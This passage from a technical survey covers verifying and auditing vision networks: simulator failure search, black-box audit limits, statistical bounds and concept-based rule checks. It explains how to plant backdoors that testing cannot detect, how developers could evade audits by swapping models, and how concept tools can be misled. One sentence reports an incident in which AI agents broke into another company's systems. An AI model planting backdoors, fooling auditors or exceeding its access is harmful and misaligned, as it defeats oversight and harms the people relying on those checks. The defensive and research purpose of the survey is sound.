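|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | 430,000 | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New model, grey | 30,000 | 0.713 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| GAN, colour | 3.86 million | 0.489 | too large to verify | too large to verify | too large to verify |
| New model, colour | 29,000 | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

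The only complete result is for the least faithful generator in the table. The GANs reproduced the average brightness of the street but lost its structure. The colour result is more informative, although the verifier had not analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells after 550 hours of GPU time. In both cases, the comparison pictures came from the CARLA simulator.

Better perception also made the proofs harder. In ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells for a small convolutional network that estimates the distance with an average error of 0.38 metres, but only ten for a larger network with an error of 0.17 metres.

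Earlier methods required generators built from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLUs, but most image generators end in a smooth function such as the sigmoid. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a way to bound these smooth functions and refine the bounds where necessary. It also acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the quality of the network in the specification. A benchmark proposed by Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, and described in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition, illustrates this limitation. The verifier has to check whether the distance requested from a generator matches the distance that the discriminator estimates from the generated image. Since the two networks were trained together, a proof would again show only that the networks agree, not that either is accurate.

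Some researchers do not use a learned generator. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) works with scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft three-dimensional blobs of colour. The formula for drawing them is known, so the method can calculate the darkest and brightest value each pixel can take as the camera moves through a range of positions. The scene model may still be wrong, but the drawing step uses no learned approximation.

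Knowing a target's exact geometry makes even stronger guarantees possible. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) starts with a target of known shape and calculates which camera positions could have produced a given black-and-white picture, up to a stated amount of noise. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to build a position estimator with a certified error limit, for pictures that contain only the target. These methods suit objects such as runway markings, whose dimensions an engineer can look up. Pedestrians have no fixed geometry, and busy streets violate the assumption of an empty background.

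### Searching a simulator for failures

An engineer who gives up on proof can test a full-sized network in a detailed simulator. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that treats the simulator as a black box. The toolkit chooses a scene, runs the simulation and scores the result, without needing a formula for any of the programs involved.

The engineer describes the scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which values can be random. One line can place a car somewhere on the centre line of a lane, and another can put a second car 5 to 8 metres behind it. Each run of the program produces a different scene that respects these constraints. The requirement is a formula about the whole vehicle's behaviour over time, such as "always stay at least a given distance from the cones". A monitor scores how clearly each simulation satisfies the formula.

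VerifAI can sample scenes at random or spread them evenly over the possibilities. It can also use the scores from earlier simulations to choose scenes that are likely to come closer to a violation. This resembles a gradient-based attack, but it changes the positions and colours of objects instead of pixels and needs no gradient from the simulator.

In one test, a car had to change lanes to avoid a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A CNN estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change began when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search could vary the positions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the orange cones when the vehicle behind them was also orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. A developer can understand this weakness at once, and random changes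 to individual pixels would be very unlikely to reveal it.

The toolkit stores the failures in a table with one column per scene feature, which helps developers find what the failures have in common. Developers can then generate similar scenes and add them to the training data.

A failure count from such a search is not a failure rate for actual use. In another test, a controller that balances a pole on a cart failed in 38 of 1,000 simulations, but that number depends on the ranges the engineer chose for the starting positions, masses and lengths. If a search finds no failures, the simulator may still be unable to produce the scenes that matter.

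A failure found in a simulator is easier to check in the real world than a proof is. If the network fails on a simulated orange car behind traffic cones, a developer who doubts the simulator can park a real one behind some cones, photograph the scene and run the network on the picture.

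## What can be established from inputs and outputs alone

Regulators, customers and outside researchers can often only submit images to a network and read its answers. This is enough to refute a rule if they find a counterexample, but showing that a rule holds is much harder.

### Levels of access

Each level in the table includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What the tester sees | Checks it adds |
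|---|---|---|
| Queries | Final answers, such as labels or boxes | Yes-or-no rules about outputs, random tests, searches in a simulator |
| Confidences | A score for each answer | Fuzzy scoring, calibration, attacks that estimate gradients from changes in the score |
| Activations | The numbers in the inner layers | Attached concept models and the monitors that rely on them |
| Weights | The whole network | Exact gradients for PGD, retraining, proofs |

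Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to inputs and outputs alone black-box access, full access to the network's internals white-box access, and anything in between grey-box access. They add "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. With the training data, for example, a tester can check whether the network was trained on the test images.

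Schwalbe and colleagues needed activations to check the rule about heads and limbs. A tester who can only query the network could run a separate arm detector on the same images and look for arms where the network predicted no person box. This can expose missed pedestrians, but it doesn't show how the tested network represents arms.

### Why a finite number of queries proves so little

Suppose a tester has tried a set S of images and every answer obeyed the rule. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider all the models that would have given the same answers. If h is the tested model and H is the class of models the developer might be using, these are

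H(h, S) = {h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S}

The test results are equally consistent with every model in this set, including any that break the rule outside S.

Such a model is easy to build. Let s(x) be a network's score for "person", and let x* be a picture of a pedestrian that nobody has tested. Define

s′(x) = s(x) − C · ReLU(1 − 255 · Σ|xᵢ − x*ᵢ|)

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, any other image differs from x* by at least 1/255 in total, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the two scores are equal. At x* the ReLU outputs 1 and the score drops by C, which can be large enough that the model no longer detects the pedestrian. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), the altered model is still an ordinary ReLU network. Replacing 255 with a smaller number extends the fault to images similar to x*.

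Queries can prove that a network obeys a rule if the rule covers few enough inputs to test them all, such as one photograph at 100 brightness settings. They can also support a proof if the tester knows a limit on how fast the network's output can change between tested images, but that limit normally has to come from the weights.

A developer can exploit the untested inputs. Godinot and colleagues study audits of demographic parity, which requires a model to give two groups of people favourable answers at the same rate. In their setting, the developer may replace the model after the audit as long as the new one repeats every answer the auditor recorded. If the developer's models can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling.

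Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could widen the gap in approval rates between two groups without changing any answer the auditor has recorded. For example, if a model approves 300 of 500 loan applicants in the first group and 250 of 500 in the second, the gap is 10 percentage points. The company could widen it by approving the 200 rejected applicants in the first group and rejecting the 250 approved ones in the second. If the auditor has recorded the answers for 100 of these 450 people, the company can still change the other 350, which adds 70 points (350/500) to the gap.

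This worst case assumes the company can deploy any classifier. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the company could widen the gap less than the theory allows. More queries always reduced the possible change but did not eliminate it. A car maker could similarly pass a test of the limb rule and then break the rule with a software update.

### What a clean test run supports

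If nobody is cheating, random testing can still limit how often a rule fails. Let p be the unknown probability that an image from the conditions of use breaks the rule. If n images are independent, the probability that none of them breaks it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To get an upper limit on p, we look for the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

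For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n images produces no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 images without a violation, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If the test finds one violation, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

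The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true violation rate is above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such test runs will show no violations. It is not the probability that a particular network is below the limit. Even a very low rate may not be low enough, since a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces a million in just over nine hours.

The bound depends on three assumptions.

- The images are independent. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 consecutive video frames cover only 100 seconds of driving and may show the same few pedestrians throughout.
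- The images come from the conditions of use, in the right proportions. A collection of sunny photographs supports no limit for night driving.
- Someone or something judges each case correctly. If the judge notices each violation with a probability of only one half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The last assumption needs care when concept models supply the terms of a rule. A computer can check without error whether the formula was true, but however many images the tester adds, the bound applies to how often the formula is violated, not to how often the network misses a pedestrian.

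Vacuous satisfaction also weakens the claim. If only 300 of the 3,000 images show a limb, the bound is still 0.1% of all images, but it is 1% of the images with limbs, which are the only ones that test the rule. The developer also has to finalize the network and the rule before the test. Repairing a fault and repeating the test on the same images does not support the bound, because the repair may work only on those images.

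### Adversaries and changed conditions

The bound limits only how often violations occur in random images, so it doesn't protect against someone who searches for a violation. The altered network above fails on a single picture that may never occur by chance, but an attacker who knows the picture can show it to the camera. In the earlier tests on handwritten digits, PGD found violations for nearly every image, while most random changes revealed none.

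Even without an attacker, the bound can fail when conditions change. Suppose a detector always breaks the rule in snow, and snow appears in 0.05% of the images. A test of 3,000 images then has a 22% chance of containing no snow and so revealing none of these violations. If 20% of the images in winter show snow, the violation rate rises to at least 20%. The bound is still useful if we know how much conditions can change. If no kind of image becomes more than k times as common, the violation rate grows by at most a factor of k. But k is 400 in this example, and no finite k exists for a kind of image that was absent before.

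*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* presents a three-step method for updating the guarantee for a new environment. The method treats the camera and the perception network as a black box but assumes that the control program and the vehicle's dynamics are known.

1. Record the true state and the network's estimate in many trial runs. From these, calculate a range for the probability of each possible estimate in each state.
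2. Use a model checker to find the worst probability of failure, β, that any combination of values in those ranges allows.
3. Collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates also lie within the ranges.

The result is that, with probability 1 − γ, the vehicle in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Wider ranges raise 1 − γ but usually lower 1 − β. This is more informative than a single limit based on the unstated assumption that nothing has changed. However, the tester needs new runs with known true states, so the method cannot show in advance that the vehicle will be safe in weather that nobody has recorded. The tests used a simulated waypoint task and a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill, both very different from street traffic.

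### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a network's answer when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can find through queries alone.

The construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one is computationally infeasible. The trainer adds a signature checker to the network, which treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. In an image, the signature could be hidden in tiny brightness changes. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network's normal answer; otherwise the network behaves exactly as before.

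The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If this holds, no efficient procedure without the secret key can find even one input on which the original and altered networks differ. Random testing would still estimate accuracy correctly, because valid signatures almost never occur by chance.

Access to the weights helps in this case, because the signature checker is easy to discover there, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that remain undetectable to someone who has all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. One applies cosine functions to random combinations of the inputs, and the other has a single hidden layer of random ReLUs. The trainer tampers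 only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and hidden patterns in random data have no efficient solution. Like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, these assumptions could be false.

The theorems do not show that honestly trained networks contain such backdoors, or that anyone can hide one in a standard CNN from a person with the weights. Proofs of robustness also remain reliable. If a correct verifier proves that no change of up to ε alters the answer for an image, no backdoor can alter it within that distance. But a correct verifier never proves a backdoored network robust. For the kinds of network that the second result covers, if no efficient program can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, an efficient and correct verifier must nearly always fail to prove the clean one robust too.

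Researchers have since tried to extend the result to ordinary image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in the final layers of trained networks, including CNNs, and added random noise to hide them. On small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. But accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect from the clean network might notice the larger drops.

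Choudhary and colleagues' proof compares the backdoored network with a clean network that has received the same kind of noise. Eggen and colleagues object that naturally trained weights do not look like this. Choudhary and colleagues reply in effect that a fair detector must accept the noisy clean network, since it behaves like the original and has no backdoor. That is reasonable if the detector has to judge intent, but a cautious buyer could refuse any network with suspicious noise in its weights.

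Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network has already learned, which they find with a linear classifier, much as a concept model does. They tested it on the CNN ResNet18 and on a vision transformer, but its undetectability is a conjecture. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds however much computing power the detector has. Their networks need a random first layer that training never changes, which rules out standard CNNs. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can do more damage than the key's owner.

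Another reply, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), limits the threat from attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned training data. To install a trigger condition this way, the training procedure must learn the condition from labelled examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many examples can repeat the procedure and recover the condition. Getting examples of the trigger may be the hard part, but Kaneko treats that as a separate question. The result does not apply to a trainer who edits the weights or chooses the random numbers.

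A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do this by using the structure of the correct answers. For example, if the true function is linear, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To evaluate a suspicious input x without querying x itself, the defender can query the network on suitably chosen random inputs, which are unlikely to contain the trigger, and combine the answers. This needs only queries and also works for some other functions, such as polynomials. Nobody knows a comparable identity for "the image shows a stop sign". Averaging the answers for slightly noisy copies of the image is a common defence against ordinary attacks, but a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for all nearby images too.

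### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit. The results depend heavily on which inputs auditors think to try, and auditors cannot separate the network from any filters around it. Many attacks that need only queries are inefficient substitutes for ones that use gradients. Queries can show that a type of failure is present, but auditors need the weights to look for evidence that it is absent. Even with the weights, they can do this only to a limited extent for large networks, as the verification results have shown.

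In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access helps by training small neural networks to audit more than a thousand simple classifiers, each of which took five numbers as input. When the networks estimated the gap between two groups, access to the classifiers' inner layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough to use them.

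The second task was to detect when a developer had replaced the answer to a query with the answer to a different input. When the auditor saw only the predicted class, the AUC stayed at about 0.5, the same as guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised it by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. More outputs do help in measuring the gap between groups, because that gap is a property of the outputs. These classifiers are much simpler than an object detector, but an auditor checking a rule about a detector's labels may likewise benefit more from extra images than from activations, as long as the developer answers honestly.

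Goyal and colleagues note that developers have reasons to limit access, including trade secrets and private data, and that people have used even query access to copy models and extract training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works for any type of model, tests the behaviour users will encounter, and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

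To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or inviting them to a secure site, as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. On-site work costs more, and designing a remote interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem. Developers can also share a small subset of the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is unlikely to pose a significant security risk. The proofs by Mangal and colleagues used only the last layer's weights, along with activations to define the scope.

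Rules about access are developing mainly for hiring software and large general-purpose models, not for pedestrian detectors. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes external evaluations. The paper proposes three standard levels of access, from queries with minimal information to full white-box access with comprehensive information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide how much access to give and often allow only queries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who test models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal safe harbour.

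Investigators who work on site may still lack useful access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

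### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to convince someone that a statement, such as a claim about a neural network, is true without revealing the information behind it.

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. The developer runs a verification method on the network.
3. The developer produces a proof that the calculation was correct and used the committed weights.
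4. The auditor checks this proof without seeing the weights.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, apply this idea to robustness and fairness. Their system, PANDA, proves that CROWN, a bound-propagation method, has established the property. Generating a proof of local robustness for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters takes five minutes, and checking it takes ten seconds. Earlier systems of this kind handled only networks about 10,000 times smaller. *FairZK* (2025) describes a fairness proof that took 343 seconds to generate for a model with 47 million parameters. It calculates a bound from the weights and summary information about the inputs, which avoids running the model on a data set.

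These systems let an auditor check a proof without seeing the weights, although producing the proof requires them. A commitment could also prevent a company from switching models after an audit, if the auditor can check that the deployed network matches the commitment. The method has the same limits as the verifier it uses, so it can't prove a property that CROWN's bounds are too loose to establish.

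To prove rules about concepts, the developer and the auditor would first have to agree on which directions in the network's activations represent each concept. For example, they would need to agree on directions for "wheels" and "ears" before the developer could prove, without revealing the activations, that "wheels" is stronger than "ears" whenever the network predicts "truck". Because the auditor cannot see the activations, they would have to trust the developer's choice of directions or demand a separate proof of how accurately those directions identify the concepts on labelled images.

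## Whether a satisfied rule shows that the network uses it

A proof that "wheels" is stronger than "ears" whenever the network predicts "truck" shows that the network obeys this rule, but not why. A network can obey a rule because the rule's condition hardly ever occurs, or because its decision depends on something that merely accompanies wheels. Mangal and colleagues describe such a rule as ensuring that the model predicts "truck" for the "right" reasons, but the proof doesn't establish that.

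### Compliance where the condition is met

Suppose an engineer checks the rule "if a limb is visible, a person is nearby" on 1,000 images. The concept models detect a limb in 20 of them, and in 10 of those 20 the detector reports no person. The other 980 images satisfy the rule vacuously, because no limb was detected. Overall compliance is therefore 990/1,000 = 99%, but compliance among the images with a detected limb is only 10/20 = 50%.

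Engineers should report both figures. The first shows how rarely a monitor would raise an alarm, and the second shows how reliable the rule is when a limb is in view. They should also report the number of relevant images, since 20 images give a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%.

If a share m of the cases meets the condition and overall compliance is C, then

compliance where the condition is met = 1 − (1 − C)/m

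This changes how we should read high scores, such as EfficientDet's lowest consistency score, 0.975, on the rule about heads and limbs. The formula is only a rough guide here because that score averages degrees of truth over pixels. A score of 0.975 would correspond to about 75% compliance on body-part pixels if they made up 10% of all pixels, and about 38% if they made up 4%.

Rewording the rule can bring the problem back. "If there is no person, there is no limb" is logically equivalent to the original rule, and the same 10 images break it. But if the detector reports no person in 700 images, 690 of those 700 comply with this version, or 98.6%. The engineer has to choose the version whose condition describes the dangerous situation, which here is a visible limb.

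### High compliance from networks that take shortcuts

Dankworth and colleagues measured rule compliance for networks trained on traffic signs marked with a coloured square that indicated the class. The table compares two of these networks with networks of the same architectures trained on ordinary signs, all measured before any retraining.

| Network | Training images | F1 | Rule compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
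| ResNet-8 | Ordinary signs | 0.831 | 94.1% |
| ResNet-8 | Signs with squares | 0.296 | 92.6% |
| ViT | Ordinary signs | 0.917 | 82.7% |
| ViT | Signs with squares | 0.132 | 86.9% |

The biased networks get most signs wrong, yet they satisfy the rules about as often as the ordinary networks do. This is partly because each mistake can break only a few rules. If the concept models are right and we set aside the faulty rule for "no entry", a wrong answer breaks at most two of the other seven rules, one for the true class and one for the reported class. A network that was always wrong would therefore still satisfy at least 71% of them.

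Dankworth and colleagues did not use compliance as their main measure, because it may reflect spurious correlations. They call for new ways to assess whether a model's reasoning is correct.

Measuring compliance only on pictures that meet the rule's condition would show that these two networks are inaccurate, but not that they use the shortcut. As long as every picture contains its square, a network can output "stop sign" for every red octagon that says "STOP" without using the sign.

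### Why a readable concept may not be used

A concept is readable at a layer if a concept model can predict it from the layer's activations. The network uses the concept if changing it would change the network's prediction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a 2026 paper on models that control robots, notes that claims about what a network "represents" range from saying that a concept is readable to saying that the network uses it.

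Even a formal proof may show only a relation between concepts that can be read from the network's representation. Suppose a representation has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each between 0.2 and 1. The head predicts "truck" when z₁ > 0.5. The strength of "wheels" is z₂, and the strength of "ears" is always 0.1. A verifier can prove that "wheels" is stronger than "ears" whenever the prediction is "truck". But z₂ has no effect on the prediction, so the network would give the same answer without information about wheels.

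Networks often carry information that their task doesn't require. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images by one feature, such as shape, while irrelevant features such as texture varied independently. The irrelevant features could already be read from the untrained networks. Training made them harder to read, but they remained readable above chance.

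Correlation can also make a network appear to use a rule that it doesn't use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested a VGG-16 network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They added an artificial microscope-lens mark, absent from the training pictures, to test pictures. The early layers encoded the mark, and the later layers filtered it out. Yet linear concept models attributed up to 12% of the total importance in the last two layers to the mark. The figure rose as they put the mark on more of the melanoma pictures, because activations that indicate melanoma then also predict the mark.

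Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome at once. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the mark in this network, and up to 43% in networks trained to rely on the mark. ICON assumes that concepts are linear. It also assigns variation shared by two concepts to the dominant one, which reduces false positives but could hide a weaker concept that the network also uses. Because ICON only observes the network, they recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

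### Moving along the concept direction

One such test measures how a small step towards the concept affects the prediction. Let v be the concept's direction in the activations and hₖ the predicted probability of class k. The sensitivity for an image x is

S(x) = ∇hₖ(e(x)) · v

which is positive if a small step along v raises the probability of class k. TCAV reports the share of the concept's images for which S is positive.

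Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, applied this test to a ResNet50 that distinguishes 1,000 classes, 117 of them dog breeds. Moving towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time. For most other classes the share was close to 50%, as expected for an irrelevant concept. The network therefore seems to use something related to dogs. However, several late layers showed no clear effect for dog breeds, and the move also affected classes for correlated concepts, such as primates.

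*Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a positive result may also come from a different concept whose direction overlaps with that of the tested concept. It recommends testing several layers and checking the expected relations between concepts. The score also counts only the sign of each effect, so a negligible effect counts as much as a large one. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* notes that sensitivity doesn't show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for the prediction.

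### Removing or swapping the concept

To test necessity, an engineer can erase the concept from the activations and run the rest of the network. If v has length 1, the simplest erasure is

z′ = z − (z · v)v

Erasing one concept at a time can miss concepts that substitute for each other. Suppose that the head predicts "truck" when the strengths of "wheels" and "metallic" add up to more than 0.5, and that both strengths are 1. Erasing either concept alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so two separate tests would suggest that neither matters, even though erasing both changes the prediction.

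*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* describes a search for minimal sets of concepts that are sufficient or necessary for a prediction. A sufficient set preserves the prediction when everything else is erased, and a necessary set changes the prediction when it is erased. The researchers tested ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP. The background concept "harbour" was sufficient by itself for some correctly classified ships, as was "forest" for some correctly classified deer.

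With 20 concepts, there are about a million combinations of concepts to erase per image. The method avoids testing them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. Overlap between concept directions is a harder problem. If "wheels" and "metallic" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, erasing "wheels" also lowers "metallic" by 0.6 times the strength of "wheels", which may leave a representation that no photograph would produce.

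Swapping in activations from another real image reduces this last problem. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles. They removed one object from a two-object picture to make a second picture, then copied activations from the network's run on one picture into its run on the other.

- In the final layers, a linear classifier could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that patch did not change the answer.
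- In the middle layers, the count was only weakly readable from the patch, but swapping it could change the answer from 1 to 2 or back.

A concept model can therefore miss information that the network uses and find information that it doesn't use. Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of pictures, but all were synthetic and came from one trained transformer. In a standard transformer, the result for the last layer also follows from the design, because the classifier reads only a separate summary token.

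An engineer can also edit the picture itself. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports tests in which researchers covered parts of birds in photographs. One tested model is supposed to expose the concepts behind its decisions, but its predictions changed while its concept scores barely did, so the scores could not explain the change. Covering part of a picture can have side effects, because the patch is itself a new feature.

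A slower test is to retrain the network without the suspected cue. Rane and colleagues' network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Results from ICON suggested that the network relied mainly on the person's sex. After they retrained it on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This drop supports the ICON result, but the smaller training set may explain part of it, and the retrained network differs from the original.

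### Control tasks for concept models

All the tests on activations depend on having the right direction for the concept. A control task checks whether the concept model could have learned its labels without help from the network's representation. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). An engineer trains the same kind of model on random labels and calculates

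selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Researchers have since applied this to models that combine images and text. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), selectivity for the correct answer was above 25% at the position where the model produces its answer, but below 10% at an earlier position meant to hold intermediate visual results. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports control accuracies of only 10.4% to 15.5% for recognising broad object classes, which supports its results on the real labels.

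Random labels reveal a concept model that memorises, but not one that has learned a related cue. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues designed a control for this second problem:

1. Train an ordinary concept model, for example for "horse".
2. Collect images without a horse that the model wrongly marks as "horse".
3. Train a second model with these mistakes as its positive examples.
4. Test both models on real pictures with and without horses.

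Across 148 concepts, the ordinary models were right 81% of the time. The second models were right 74% of the time without having seen any examples of the concept, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the ordinary models' accuracy may therefore come from the concept's surroundings, such as roads for "car". The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because step 2 selects images that resemble the concept according to the first model.

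Concept models matched their concepts better when they learned from outlines of the object and applied the same weights at every position. The body-part models of Schwalbe and colleagues meet both conditions, so they may match their concepts better than classifiers trained on whole images.

The audit of bird photographs found that the concept labels contradict each other so often that near-perfect accuracy in predicting them suggests a model has recognised the species and inferred the concepts from it.

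### Three causes of a violation

When a monitor reports a limb without a person, the network, the concept model or the rule may be at fault.

The network was at fault when EfficientDet missed people whose faces were slightly hidden. The limbs were real, and so were the people.

A network can appear to break a rule because a concept model is wrong. Under one of Dankworth and colleagues' traffic-sign rules, a sign is a 50 km/h limit exactly when it is circular, is white with a red border, and shows "50". ResNet-8's concept model for the "50" symbol had an F1 of only 0.287. If the concept model misses the symbol on a sign that the network classifies correctly, the network appears to break the rule.

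A statue breaks the rule about limbs even when neither model makes an error, because it has arms and legs but is not a person. The rule therefore needs an exception.

To tell these causes apart, a reviewer has to look at the picture and answer two questions:

| Is there really a limb? | Is there really a person? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network missed the person |
| No | No | The concept model saw a limb that is not there |
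| Yes | No | The rule does not cover this case |
| No | Yes | Both models erred, and the alarm was right by luck |

Reviewing a random sample of alarms this way shows which cause is most common, and each cause needs a different remedy. If the network misses people, it needs more training images of people like those it missed. If the concept model mistakes branches for arms, it needs more pictures of trees without people. If statues cause the alarms, the engineer can change the rule to "if there is a limb and no statue, there is a person", but this requires a concept model for "statue", which will also make mistakes.

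Another option is to tolerate some violations. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks*, found that even undisturbed concept predictions rarely satisfy every rule. They give each rule a weight between 0 and 1 according to how reliable it is. If all the rules can hold together, their system accepts a set of predictions when

exp(−total weight of the broken rules) > t

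With t = 0.5, breaking a rule of weight 0.2 gives 0.82, which passes, while breaking one of weight 0.9 gives 0.41, which raises an alarm. For a sculpture park, an engineer could give the rule about limbs a lower weight. After an alarm, the system corrects the concepts to fit the rules and the predicted class, then predicts the class again from the corrected concepts. Li and colleagues can rely on the first predicted class here because they assume that disturbances affect only the concepts. An engineer can't make that assumption for a pedestrian monitor, whose purpose is to find errors in the network's prediction.

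### Misleading the concept tools

Small input changes can mislead concept tools just as they mislead classifiers. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, slightly altered the example images that define a concept. TCAV could then report, without any change to the classifier, that polka dots matter for recognising zebras or that stripes do not.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed that a concept's direction can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept, and that an attacker can exploit this. Results can be unstable without an attacker too. When Rane and colleagues tested a second artificial mark that the network had never seen in training, its share of the importance under one standard method ranged from 0.5% to 11%, depending on small differences between test sets.

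A rule check fails most seriously when the concept model no longer detects limbs, because the rule is then vacuously satisfied and the check reports no violation. Engineers can reduce this risk by controlling who may change the example images and by training several concept models with different negative examples. If the models disagree about whether a rule holds, the result is not reliable enough to report.

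### What an alarm can do without explaining the network

A rule can be useful for monitoring a network even if the network doesn't use it. If the arm model finds an arm and the detector draws no box, the software can slow the car down or save the picture for review, whether or not the detector uses arms to find people. The monitor's usefulness depends on how many missed pedestrians it catches and how often its alarms are false, and engineers can measure both on labelled images.

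The monitor may even work better if the detector doesn't rely on arms. Suppose a detector reported a person exactly when its activations indicated an arm. It would use the concept fully and never break the rule. But whenever the encoder failed to register an arm, the detector would miss the person and the monitor would raise no alarm. The monitor can catch a missed person only if the activations still contain information about the arm when the detector fails.

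Whether the network uses a rule matters more when an engineer wants to predict its behaviour in new conditions. A network that identifies stop signs by a coloured square can obey every rule about stop signs when the pictures contain the square, but fail on a real road where the square is missing.
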